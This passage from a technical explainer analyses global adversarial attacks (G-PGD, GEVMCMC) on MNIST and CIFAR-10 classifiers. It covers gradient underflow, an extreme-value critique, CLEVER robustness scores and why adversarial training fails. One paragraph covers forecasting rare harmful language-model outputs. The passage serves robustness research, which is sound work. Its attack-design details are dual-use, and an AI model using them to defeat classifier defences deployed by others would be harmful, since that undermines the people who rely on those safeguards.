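A little noise gets the attack moving, but in the one-input classifier it doesn't produce a walk. With probabilities as the label, the gradient at x₁ is proportional to the probability of class 1 at x₁ minus the probability at x₂, so each input moves away from the other. Suppose x₁ starts just to the left of x₂, near 0.3, and moves to about 0.2. The attack then pushes x₂ to the right, but x₂ is already at the edge of the box around x₁, so it stays near 0.3. Both inputs remain there, in class 1, in every later round. A class label pushes both inputs in the same direction, so they can overtake each other on the way to the boundary. The two training methods don't need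 such a walk, since they only search around a fixed image.

### Gradients that round to zero

Even with a class label, p − y can be zero if the network is extremely confident. For example, when both inputs start at 0.6 in the steepest one-input classifier (k = 200), the probability of class 0 is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero and computes a gradient of exactly zero. G-FGSM and G-IFGSM therefore never leave 0.6, and G-PGD moves only through its random changes.

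The same search works from 0.3 because the probability of class 0 there is about 10⁻²⁶, which the format can represent, and the sign of the gradient is correct. A search that starts in the wrong place can therefore find no global pairs, even in a classifier whose worst pair has a loss near 20.

The problem occurs in trained networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty voting bubbles that each network classified correctly. In a 20-layer network trained on such bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000. In a smaller network, it was zero for every filled bubble but no empty ones. That network's average probability for the wrong class was 0.0 on the filled bubbles and about 10⁻²¹ on the empty ones, which was large enough to leave a nonzero gradient.

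*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined a proposed defence that deliberately pushes a network into this state. More than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero and plain FGSM failed, but a slightly modified version that estimated the gradient more stably was highly successful. For one type of network, this version scaled down the scores before softmax, which leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged. In the example above, dividing the scores by 10 raises the probability of class 0 at 0.6 to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which allows the walk to begin.

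Rounding can also distort nonzero gradients. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) proposes a loss with a scaling factor chosen to keep these errors small, and reports stronger attacks than with cross-entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues describe no such correction. Their search needs one only while the two predictions agree, because p − y is large when a confident prediction differs from the label.

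### Leaving the valid images

The definition of a global pair requires both inputs to lie in Ω, but the printed algorithm doesn't enforce this. Its Clip function only returns an input to the box around the other one. If a gradient step would darken a pixel that is already black, the attack can set it to −0.1. The other input can then go down to −0.2, and after 100 rounds on MNIST the values can be as low as −20. A program for global attacks also needs to limit pixels to valid brightness values, as the Clip function of Kurakin and colleagues does. This limit is easy to add because the input at the centre of the box is valid, so the box always contains a valid point. The code used for the experiments may well have included it.

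An image with valid pixel values can still be illegible. The pair loss has no term that rewards looking like a digit, and the attack changes background pixels as readily as those that form the stroke. After five rounds on MNIST, the original 7 may have vanished. Restricting the search to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) notes that one generally doesn't exist. Adding a "meaningless" class doesn't keep the images legible either. An attack on a 7 lowers the probability of 7 whichever class replaces it, so the first boundary the pair reaches may be the one between "7" and "meaningless", and a pair there counts as a success.

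### Pairs that get stuck

Gradient steps increase the loss from the pair's current position, so they may lead only to a low local maximum, and some searches never reach a boundary. For example, the probability of class 1 might dip to 70% at some point and rise again on both sides, with the boundary much farther away. Both inputs have class 1 as their label, so both move to the bottom of the dip and stay there, where the pair loss is 0.36 and their predictions still match. The random changes in G-PGD can move an input out of a narrow dip but not out of one much wider than ε.

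More gradient steps per turn would not help, since Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a few steps within a box. They also found that repeated runs within one box reach similar final losses, but this need not hold for a global search, where runs can end at different stretches of the boundary, some much steeper than others.

The search can also reach the boundary and still miss the worst pair there. With k = 15 and both inputs starting at 0.25 instead of 0.3, x₁ moves to 0.15, then x₂ to 0.05, then x₁ to −0.05. The predictions now differ, and each later attack pushes its input away from the boundary until it reaches the edge of the box. The search ends at −0.05 and 0.05 with a loss of 1.14, although a nearby pair has a loss of 1.70. Random changes do not help, because the 30 steps that follow return the input to the same edge. Both inputs would have to shift 0.05 to the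 left together to reach the higher loss, but the algorithm moves only one input at a time.

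## Searching with random sampling guided by extreme values

Hu and colleagues designed another global attack, GEVMCMC, to escape the low local maxima where G-PGD can get stuck. It draws many random pairs around the current one, moves both inputs together and sometimes accepts a lower loss. The name combines the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which describes the largest of many random numbers, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method of sampling by random walk.

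### The largest of many losses

Suppose a program draws pairs at random, and the share of pairs with a loss above l is e⁻ˡ. Only 1.8% of pairs have a loss above 4. If the program draws 59 pairs independently, the largest loss is below 4 only when all 59 losses are, which has a probability of (1 − e⁻⁴)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.34, so it is above 4 about two times in three. Another block of 59 pairs would give a different largest loss, so this maximum is a random number with its own distribution.

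The exact distribution of the maximum depends on the distribution of a single loss, which nobody knows for a trained network. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem offers a way round this. If the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution settles into a stable shape as n grows (after suitable shifting and rescaling), that shape always belongs to the GEV family:

F(l) = exp(−(1 + ξ(l − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)) if ξ ≠ 0

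F(l) = exp(−exp(−(l − μ)/σ)) if ξ = 0

Here F(l) is the probability that the maximum is at most l. The location μ determines where the curve lies, since 37% of maxima fall below μ whatever the other parameters are. The scale σ determines how widely the maxima spread. In the example above, μ = ln 59 ≈ 4.08, σ = 1 and ξ = 0 fit well, and also give a 0.34 probability that the maximum is below 4.

The shape ξ determines how quickly very high values become rare. With μ = 10 and σ = 1, it has the following effect:

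| Shape ξ | Name of the family | Highest possible maximum | Chance of a maximum above 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Fréchet | No limit | 11% |
| 0 | Gumbel | No limit | 4.9% |
| −0.3 | Reverse Weibull | 13.3 | 0.05% |

A network's pair loss has a finite maximum on valid images, which rules out the Fréchet family. Hu and colleagues loosely propose this maximum as a measure of global robustness. The upper limit of a fitted reverse Weibull curve could in principle estimate it, but GEVMCMC uses the curve only to decide which pairs to accept.

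### A random walk with an acceptance rule

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is useful when a program can calculate how probable one value is relative to another but can't draw values directly. The program moves randomly among the possible values and adjusts its steps so that, in the long run, it visits each value in proportion to its probability. "Markov chain" means that the next step depends only on the current position.

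The best-known version is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current value x, the program draws a candidate x′ from a proposal distribution q(x′ | x), which the designer chooses so that it is easy to sample. If π is the target distribution, the program accepts the candidate with probability

min{1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / (π(x) q(x′ | x))}

and otherwise stays at x for another round.

Suppose a target has only two values, A and B, and A is three times as probable as B. If the program proposes B from A as often as it proposes A from B, it accepts every move from B to A but only a third of those from A to B. Once it is at A three times as often as at B, it makes equally many moves in each direction, so the ratio stays at three to one. The two q terms correct for unequal proposals. If the program proposed B from A twice as often as the reverse, the rule would lower the acceptance probability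 for moves from A to B from a third to a sixth.

### One run of GEVMCMC

In the experiments each run lasts 100 rounds. The early rounds are ordinary G-PGD, 10 on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, because the GEV curve needs some high losses to start from. After this warm-up, every round has the same steps:

1. Draw a block of 59 pairs independently from the proposal distribution around the current pair.
2. Compute the pair loss of each and keep the pair with the highest.
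3. Fit the GEV distribution to the k highest losses found so far, including those in the current block. The fit uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the μ, σ and ξ under which these losses would have been most probable.
4. Accept the new pair with the probability below, or else keep the current pair.
5. Save whichever pair is now current.

The acceptance probability has the Metropolis–Hastings form, with the GEV density p (the slope of F) as the target:

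min{1, p(new loss) q(current | new) / (p(current loss) q(new | current))}

Hu and colleagues give no value for k and no reason for the number 59. That number may come from a common sampling rule, since 59 is the smallest number of independent draws with at least a 95% chance of including one from the top 5% (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951).

A run on MNIST evaluates 90 × 59 = 5,310 random pairs after the warm-up. Each round runs the network on 118 images and computes one or two gradients, whereas a G-PGD round computes 60 gradients. Computing a gradient takes roughly two to three times as long as a plain evaluation, so a round of either attack takes about the same time.

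### How the program proposes a pair

The program describes a pair by its centre c and a difference vector Δ, so that x₁ = c + Δ and x₂ = c − Δ. It draws c and Δ separately. Only Δ affects the distance between the inputs, so the centre can move freely.

Both parts use g, the gradient of the pair loss with respect to the centre, scaled to length 1. The new centre comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) around the old centre, with covariance matrix

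λ₀² I + (λₘ² − λ₀²) g gᵀ

This matrix gives the centre a standard deviation of λₘ along the gradient g and a smaller one, λ₀, in every other direction. In two dimensions, the region of likely centres is an ellipse stretched along g. Each entry of Δ is ε/2 or −ε/2, and it has the same sign as the corresponding entry of g with probability p_B. The two inputs therefore differ by exactly ε in every pixel, and most of these differences are in the direction that raises the loss.

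| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| λₘ, typical step along the gradient | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| λ₀, typical step in each other direction | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Typical total step across the gradient | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| p_B | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Average number of entries in Δ with the "wrong" sign | 39 | 31 |

On MNIST, the centre moves about 0.03 in each of the 783 directions across the gradient, for a total distance of about √783 × 0.03 ≈ 0.84. A typical proposal thus goes seven times as far across the gradient as along it. In any single pixel, the random part of the step is about 0.03, while the part that follows the gradient is only about 0.004 if the gradient is spread evenly over the image.

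Choosing the best of 59 makes up for much of this. If the loss is roughly linear over such distances, movement perpendicular to the gradient hardly changes it, so the best pair has usually moved far along the gradient. The largest of 59 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.28 here. GEVMCMC still moves slowly compared with G-PGD, which can change every pixel by 0.2 in a round, and it relies on the warm-up to reach a boundary. If the gradient is exactly zero, as it was for many of the voting bubbles in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, scaling it to length 1 means dividing zero by zero, so the program needs a special rule.

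Because it can move the centre, GEVMCMC can also escape the pair where G-PGD got stuck in the one-input classifier (k = 15, ε = 0.1). That pair had a loss of 1.14, and GEVMCMC can propose shifting both inputs together, which raises the loss to almost 1.70. With the MNIST settings, a block of 59 proposals has an 84% chance of containing a pair with a loss of at least 1.58.

### Why the walk does not sample the GEV distribution

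Hu and colleagues state that the walk's distribution converges to the GEV distribution. They give no proof, and an analysis of the printed formulas suggests that it doesn't. (Their program may have differed from the printed algorithm.)

A search for large losses should accept every improvement, but the GEV density falls on both sides of its peak. Suppose the fitted curve has location 10, scale 1 and shape 0, so that its peak is at 10, and suppose the proposals are symmetric, so that the q terms cancel. From a pair with a loss of 10, the rule accepts moves with these probabilities:

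| Loss of the new pair | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.00001% |
| 8 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 49% |
| 11 | 69% |
| 12 | 32% |
| 13 | 13% |

The program rejects a pair with a loss of 13 about seven times in eight, and if it accepts one, it always accepts a move back to 10. This matters less over several rounds, because losses from rejected pairs remain in the history. Each high loss pulls the fitted curve upwards, so the program is more likely to accept the next one. The rule also allows small drops in loss but almost never large ones, so it does little to help the search escape a deep local maximum.

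Another difficulty is that the GEV distribution describes losses, while the walk moves among pairs. A correct Metropolis–Hastings walk with target p visits each *pair* in proportion to the density at that pair's loss. If 1,000 times as many pairs have a loss near 9 as near 10, the walk spends almost 500 times as long near 9, although the density there is only half as high. Even with a perfect fit and unlimited time, the losses along the walk would not follow the GEV distribution.

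The theorem also doesn't justify the fit well, because it concerns the maxima of equal-sized blocks of independent draws from one distribution. GEVMCMC fits the curve to the k highest losses in its history, several of which may come from the same block. The draws within a block are independent, but each block is drawn around a pair chosen partly from the results of earlier blocks, so the distribution shifts from round to round. Even when all draws are independent, the highest values in a single sample follow a different family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. Refitting also changes the target in every round, so the walk has no fixed distribution to approach in its 70 or 90 rounds.

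The q terms in the ratio are also wrong because they use the density of a single proposal, while the program proposes the best of 59. The density of the best pair is 59 · q · G⁵⁸, where G is the share of single proposals with a lower loss. This is 3 times the single-proposal density when G is 0.95, but 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ times when G is 0.5. Suppose G is 0.95 for the move from the current pair to the new one and 0.5 for the move back. The correct acceptance ratio is then about 10¹⁶ times smaller than the printed one, so a correct sampler would almost never make this move.

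Multiple-try Metropolis is a valid way to use several candidates. As *A Review of Multiple Try MCMC algorithms for Signal Processing* (2018) explains, the program draws N candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with larger weights. It then draws N − 1 auxiliary candidates around the chosen one and compares the total weights of the two groups. For N = 59, this means drawing 58 extra pairs per round, which GEVMCMC doesn't do.

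The difference vectors cause further problems. On MNIST, each entry of Δ that matches the gradient's sign contributes a factor of 0.95 to q, and each mismatch contributes 0.05, so one additional mismatch makes a vector 19 times less probable. The number of mismatches typically varies by about six from draw to draw, which changes q by a factor of 19⁶, or about 47 million. These chance differences can outweigh anything the GEV density contributes. After the warm-up, q can even be zero, because G-PGD may leave the two inputs equal in some pixel, while the proposal distribution only produces pairs that differ by ε in every pixel. It could then never produce the old pair from the new one, and the printed rule would reject every move. The losses in the experiments rose quickly after the warm-up, so the program must have handled this case differently.

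GEVMCMC is therefore better understood as a heuristic optimiser than as a sampler with guarantees. Picking the best of 59 candidates raises the loss, the random steps spread the search out, and the acceptance rule sometimes lets it move to a lower loss. It found higher losses than the gradient attacks in most of the experiments, but Hu and colleagues did not compare it with a version that simply accepts every improvement, so their results don't show how much the extreme-value part contributes. A program can directly check each pair the search finds, so the errors in the theory don't invalidate those pairs. The errors do matter if someone takes a finished search as evidence that no worse pair exists.

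### Extreme values as a robustness score

An earlier method, CLEVER, estimates how far every adversarial example must lie from a given image, without relying on any particular attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The estimate starts from the predicted class's lead, which is its score minus the score of a rival class. If the lead is 6 and can't fall by more than 20 per unit of distance, the rival can't overtake within a distance of 6/20 = 0.3. The lead's largest rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant, and it equals the largest size of the lead's gradient in the region around the image.

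Nobody can compute the gradient at every point of the region, so Weng and colleagues estimate its maximum size. They compute the gradient at random points, in 500 batches of 1,024, and keep the largest size from each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull curve to the 500 maxima and use its upper limit to estimate the Lipschitz constant. This is a much more standard use of the theorem than GEVMCMC's, because the points are independent and the batches are equal in size. The method takes 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival class. In a standard statistical test, the maxima were consistent with the curve for nearly all of the images.

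The scores looked plausible on average but were less reliable for individual images. For an ordinary MNIST network, the estimated safe distance averaged 0.72 in straight-line distance, while the closest adversarial examples from a strong attack averaged 1.50. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, with the least likely class as the rival, the score for 25% of the images was larger than the distance to an adversarial example that an attack had already found. The supposed lower bound was false for those images, so a good fit to the observed maxima evidently does not guarantee a correct upper limit. Weng and colleagues note, however, that the bound was fairly close. The share of false bounds was 4% for two other ImageNet networks.

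Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely changes the images, so the network remains vulnerable. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one. CLEVER therefore measures a gradient of zero at the points it samples and rates the network as extremely robust.

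The method is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a sampled point is to land on one. Numerical rounding can have the same effect, for instance when it makes a saturated unit's gradient exactly zero. A user therefore can't tell from a good CLEVER score whether the network is robust or the measurement has failed.

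Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue in their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know if it contains a staircase and can calculate the gradient as if the staircase were absent. The researchers tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with the runner-up class as the rival. The average CLEVER score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when images were first reduced to 3 bits per colour, and 0.115 when they were first compressed as JPEGs. Neither step made the network look more robust than it was. The researchers add that CLEVER uses the network's outputs before softmax, which avoids the rounding of extreme probabilities.

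This resolves the staircase example for anyone who knows about the staircase. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that an informed user might get reasonable estimates, and his main points still hold because the score is an estimate and can be wrong without warning. Hu and colleagues cite his paper as a reason not to rely on estimated Lipschitz constants. Their use of extreme values is safer because the estimate only guides the search.

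### Forecasting failures that nobody has observed

Since 2025, papers have again used extreme values to forecast rare failures, usually from a plain random sample. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) reports that a small test set is enough to estimate how often a network's error exceeds a threshold, and by how much on average. This requires knowing the correct answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses the probability of a specified unwanted output, which a program can read from the model.

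This forecast also uses the highest scores in the history, but with a method suited to extreme values. The program scores a sample of prompts by how close the model comes to failing and plots the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them. It then fits a straight line and extends it. If the share of prompts above a score falls tenfold with each extra point, and one prompt in 1,000 scores above 3, extending the line gives an estimate of one in a million above 6. The choice of curve can greatly affect the forecast. In tests involving 19 dangerous substances, a log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extreme scores and, as a result, severely underestimated how often the model would produce the unwanted output.

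The straight line can fail too. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to forecast the highest score on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the score was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. One reason they give is that a kind of prompt may be too rare to appear in the sample but common enough to appear in use, and no curve fitted to the common prompts can predict the scores of the rare ones. They respond by training the model until its highest scores follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Extrapolating from a global attack's losses to the largest loss in Ω would have the same problem, since the steepest part of the boundary may lie in a region that no run visited.

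Other recent work searches for failures directly. Schwarzer and Niekum cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that apply *importance sampling* to language models, and multilevel splitting is a related approach. Importance sampling draws inputs that are likely to cause failures, then corrects for how much more often it drew them than users would send them. If the sampler draws some kind of prompt 1,000 times as often as users would send it, each failure on such a prompt counts as a thousandth of a failure. The corrected total is an estimate of how often the model will fail in use. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous, even in a test.

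GEVMCMC also favours inputs that are likely to fail, but it does not compute weights to correct for this. Such weights would require a natural distribution of inputs, and Ω has none. The share of global pairs among the attack's outputs therefore does not estimate how common they are in the input space.

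## What the attacks found on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues tested their global attacks on two image classifiers and, for comparison, ran FGSM, IFGSM and PGD as ordinary local attacks on the same networks. The MNIST classifier is a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and it reached 99.43% accuracy after 40 epochs (passes through the training set). For CIFAR-10, they trained VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, for 300 epochs and reached 94.25% accuracy.

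### An eleventh class for static

Both networks sort images into eleven classes, the usual ten plus a "meaningless" class. Hu and colleagues filled the extra class with random noise images, 6,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, making it about as large as each of the others. They also added 10,000 noise images to each test set. Because the noise images are labeled, local attacks can start from them too, so every attack in the comparison started from both real test images and noise.

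The class is narrower than its name suggests. The paper describes the images only as random. If each pixel is chosen uniformly between black (0) and white (1), the average brightness of a 28-by-28 image almost always falls between 0.47 and 0.53. Static with an average brightness of 0.3 looks just as meaningless to a person, but the training set would contain nothing like it, so the network might put it in any of the eleven classes.

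Other networks also classify noise with great confidence. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) computed images backwards from a chosen output, adding random changes that left each linear layer's output unchanged. The images look like noise, but the networks gave them near-perfect classification scores. If a global attack finds two noise images that a network labels as a ship and a frog, the cause may be that the training set contained too few kinds of noise.

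### What the pairs look like

The published examples all come from GEVMCMC and show the images at the start of a run and after 100 rounds. Some CIFAR-10 runs began with static that the network classified as meaningless and ended with two nearly identical images of static that it assigned to different object classes. Other runs, on both datasets, began with an image from an ordinary class and ended with two predictions that differed from each other and from the original class.

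In two more striking MNIST runs, the network gave the two final images different labels. One run began with static and ended with a pair that a person might read as an 8. The other began with a test image of a different digit and ended with a pair that looks like a 4. These digits are a by-product of following the network's outputs. If both images in the first pair are 8s, at least one of their labels is wrong. A local attack limited to changes of 0.1 could not have reached this pair from static.

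Hu and colleagues interpreted the images this way themselves, without asking other people to classify the pairs. They also don't report how many of the final pairs look like anything recognizable, and a few selected examples aren't enough to tell whether readable digits are common or rare.

### Attack rates before and after adversarial training

After ordinary training, Hu and colleagues used adversarial training for 40 more epochs on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. For each epoch, they attacked the network from the previous epoch with 30 steps of PGD, then trained on the altered images and the original training set with equal weight. Standard adversarial training always attacks the current network, so this version may be somewhat weaker. The perturbation limit was presumably the same as in the attacks, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

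Each global attack started from 100 test images and 100 noise images. It ran for 100 rounds and saved one pair for each image in each round, giving 10,000 pairs for each kind of start. Its attack rate is the share of these pairs with two different predictions. The local attacks ran once on each of 10,000 test images and 10,000 noise images. In the table, L-PGD is the local version of PGD. The losses are averages over all outputs, including failures.

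| Dataset and start | Attack | Attack rate before | Attack rate after | Average loss before | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test images | L-PGD | 29.59% | 3.88% | 1.16 | 0.13 |
| | G-PGD | 99.94% | 99.50% | 10.18 | 8.61 |
| | GEVMCMC | 99.93% | 99.38% | 14.91 | 9.91 |
| MNIST, noise | L-PGD | 49.44% | 0.00% | 1.13 | 0.00 |
| | G-PGD | 100.00% | 99.58% | 6.58 | 12.07 |
| | GEVMCMC | 100.00% | 99.55% | 12.67 | 12.04 |
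| CIFAR-10, test images | L-PGD | 43.92% | 21.19% | 3.51 | 0.92 |
| | G-PGD | 99.71% | 98.26% | 11.30 | 4.77 |
| | GEVMCMC | 99.58% | 98.25% | 8.94 | 5.47 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | L-PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | G-PGD | 98.33% | 95.88% | 6.70 | 3.03 |
| | GEVMCMC | 98.37% | 95.89% | 7.18 | 3.67 |

On MNIST test images, adversarial training reduced L-PGD's (local) attack rate from 29.59% to 3.88%, but G-PGD's (global) stayed above 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "shows none or little defense to global attacks".

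The attack rate only weakly supports this conclusion. Every classifier that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and the rate mostly measures how soon the search reaches it. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the 99.50% attack rate for searches starting from test images means 50 failures among 10,000 saved pairs. Those failures came from at most 50 of the 100 runs, so at least 50 runs found a global pair in their first round.

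In that first round, however, the second input can already end up 0.3 away from the test image, because it starts up to 0.1 away and can then move by 0.2. L-PGD can move at most 0.1 from the image, so the gap between 3.88% and 99.50% comes partly from the larger distance. Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of their MNIST network drop sharply just beyond its training limit of 0.3, and a network trained at 0.1 would probably also do badly against an ordinary local attack at 0.3. Hu and colleagues' tables don't include that test. Training at a larger limit would presumably delay the search, but in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), adversarial training on MNIST stopped reducing the loss once the limit exceeded about 0.35.

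Adversarial training seems to have slowed the search on CIFAR-10. When G-PGD started from test photographs, it failed in an average of 0.3 rounds per run before adversarial training and 1.7 after. When it started from noise, the average rose from 1.7 to 4.1. If the failures came at the start of the runs, before the pairs reached a boundary, a typical run from noise needed about five rounds to succeed against the defended network. By then an input can be 0.055, or 14/255, away from its starting image. This delay barely lowers the attack rate because nearly all of the remaining 95 rounds count as successes.

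### What a loss of 4.77 means

Hu and colleagues don't name the loss they report. Cross-entropy is the most likely candidate because it is the usual choice for such classifiers and is consistent with the published numbers. If so, each loss converts into a probability. G-PGD's average loss of 4.77 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network corresponds to e^−4.77, or about 0.85%. The network ranks a class first at one input but gives it a probability of less than 1% at the other, although no pixel differs by more than 0.005 between the two. Before adversarial training, the average loss was 11.30, which corresponds to a probability of one in 81,000.

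The conversion gives a typical probability rather than the average. Suppose half of the pairs have a loss of 1 and half have a loss of 8.54. The average loss is again 4.77, but the probabilities are 37% and 0.02%, which average 18%. So two attacks with the same average loss can find quite different sets of pairs.

Adversarial training made the disagreement in the typical pair much milder, but even at 0.85% it is substantial. A class that ranks first among eleven must have a probability of at least 9%, so it loses at least nine tenths of that probability over a change of about one brightness level in 255.

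### Whether adversarial training helped

The average loss is more informative than the attack rate here, but the results conflict. On CIFAR-10, G-PGD's average loss fell by more than half with adversarial training, whether the attack started from test images or noise. On MNIST, it fell slightly when the attack started from test images but rose from 6.58 to 12.07 when it started from noise, which looks as if adversarial training had made the network worse.

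GEVMCMC's results suggest another explanation for the rise. Starting from noise, it reached an average of 12.67 on the MNIST network before adversarial training and 12.04 afterwards. The ordinary network therefore already had pairs as severe as those G-PGD later found in the defended one. G-PGD apparently missed them and found less severe pairs elsewhere on the boundary. A higher figure can mean either that the network got worse or that the search improved.

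Taking the best result of the four global attacks in each case reduces this problem:

| Dataset and start | Highest average loss, before → after | Highest single loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test images | 14.91 → 9.91 | 24.93 → 18.28 |
| MNIST, noise | 12.67 → 12.07 | 20.04 → 19.59 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 11.30 → 5.47 | 13.55 → 10.89 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 7.18 → 3.67 | 11.10 → 6.99 |

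All eight figures fall, though the two for MNIST from noise hardly change. Adversarial training helped by the largest pair loss, the measure that Hu and colleagues propose, but it didn't help enough. At a loss of 10.89, the network still gives a class a probability of one in 54,000 for an input right next to one where it ranks that class first.

Local training seems to protect mainly the area around the training images. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the highest loss L-PGD reached from any of the 10,000 noise images was 0.05, so the probability of "meaningless" never fell below 95%. Yet at least 58 of G-PGD's 100 runs from noise found a pair in the first round, within 0.3 of where they started. The network is very stable inside the boxes around noise images but changes abruptly not far outside them.

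Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, found the same weakness with legible, labelled images. They attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network released by Mądry and colleagues, after changing the contrast and brightness of the test digits. On the original digits, a strong local attack with ε = 0.3 succeeded 9.70% of the time. When they turned the black background dark grey and left the brightest strokes white, the network still classified 98.1% of the digits correctly, but the attack succeeded on 99.95% of them, even with ε reduced to 0.21 to match the lower contrast.

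Reducing the contrast by a tenth, a milder change, had less consistent effects. The success rate was 75.20% at the original limit of 0.3 but only 15.20% at 0.27. Zhang and colleagues also measured each unaltered test image's distance from the training images, using a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. On MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often on the more distant images. These results are better evidence than pairs of static that the gaps in adversarial training matter, because a user could easily submit a digit on a grey background.

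### Gradient steps against random sampling

Hu and colleagues also compared GEVMCMC with the gradient attacks run by run. Starting from the same 100 images, they counted how often GEVMCMC's final pair had the higher loss. Against G-PGD, the counts were as follows:

| Network | From test images | From noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 80 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
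| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 12 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 74 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

GEVMCMC wins seven of the eight comparisons, with about the same computing time. The exception is the ordinary CIFAR-10 network attacked from test photographs, where it loses 88 times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this case but don't explain it. The larger images and smaller ε can't fully explain the loss, because both also apply to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where GEVMCMC wins 74 times. The kind of network can't fully explain it either, because GEVMCMC wins 73 times on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network when the attacks start from noise.

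One entry in the full comparison looks odd. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, starting from test photographs, GEVMCMC beats G-IFGSM 69 times but G-FGSM only 33 times, even though G-IFGSM has a much higher average loss than G-FGSM (11.02 against 8.72). The averages and counts can both be correct, because the averages cover all 100 rounds and the counts cover only the last. But G-IFGSM's losses would have to be much weaker relative to the other methods' in the last round than they are on average.

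G-FGSM, which needs the least computation of the attacks, did surprisingly well on the ordinary MNIST network. Starting from noise, it reached an average loss of 9.62, compared with 6.58 for G-PGD, which computes far more gradients. Its highest loss, 20.04, was even slightly above GEVMCMC's. Its full-sized steps often overshoot, which may keep the pair from settling at the nearest maximum, as it would with smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, however, G-PGD had the higher average loss in every case. A tester who wants the worst pair therefore has good reason to run several attacks and keep the pair with the highest loss.

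On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the labelled attack L-PGD reached a loss of 11.03 from a test photograph, higher than any of the global attacks (10.89 at most). L-PGD had 10,000 photographs to try, while the global attacks had 100. It also measures loss against the true label, so a photograph that the network confidently misclassifies before any attack can have a high loss even if it belongs to no global pair.

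### One hundred starts and two networks

The 10,000 pairs behind each attack rate come from 100 runs, and successive pairs in a run can be nearly the same, so the number of independent tests is closer to 100. That is enough to support GEVMCMC's 97 wins on MNIST, but a result such as 67 of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 57% to 75%. The experiments also used one trained network for each condition. Training another from different random weights might change the average losses by an unknown amount.

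The global attacks could move farther from their starting images than the local attacks, which made the comparison uneven. The difference in gradient computations was smaller. G-PGD starts from so few images that it computes only twice as many gradients in total as L-PGD. A fairer test would compare the global attacks with local attacks at several larger distance limits, or count how many *runs* find a pair within a fixed distance.

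The limits are small, a third of the usual value on MNIST and about a sixth of the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise the altered images almost perfectly. Even so, the experiments don't show whether a network trained at the usual limits would have milder worst pairs.

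Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a modern network. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Hu and colleagues' study only as a preprint. Later studies pursued related aims with other methods. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for rare counterexamples among meaningful inputs and proposed using them for adversarial training. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on five datasets, from MNIST to the much larger ImageNet. They looked for single images for which a network gives nearly equal scores to different classes, but didn't limit how far these could be from the original, so their results don't test the attack rates reported in 2019.

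## Why every useful classifier has global pairs, and which definitions avoid this

The high attack rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are less alarming than they look, because a much simpler method than the attacks of Hu and colleagues always finds a global pair in any image classifier that predicts at least two classes. The method requires only two inputs that the network puts in different classes, and it uses no gradients or random sampling.

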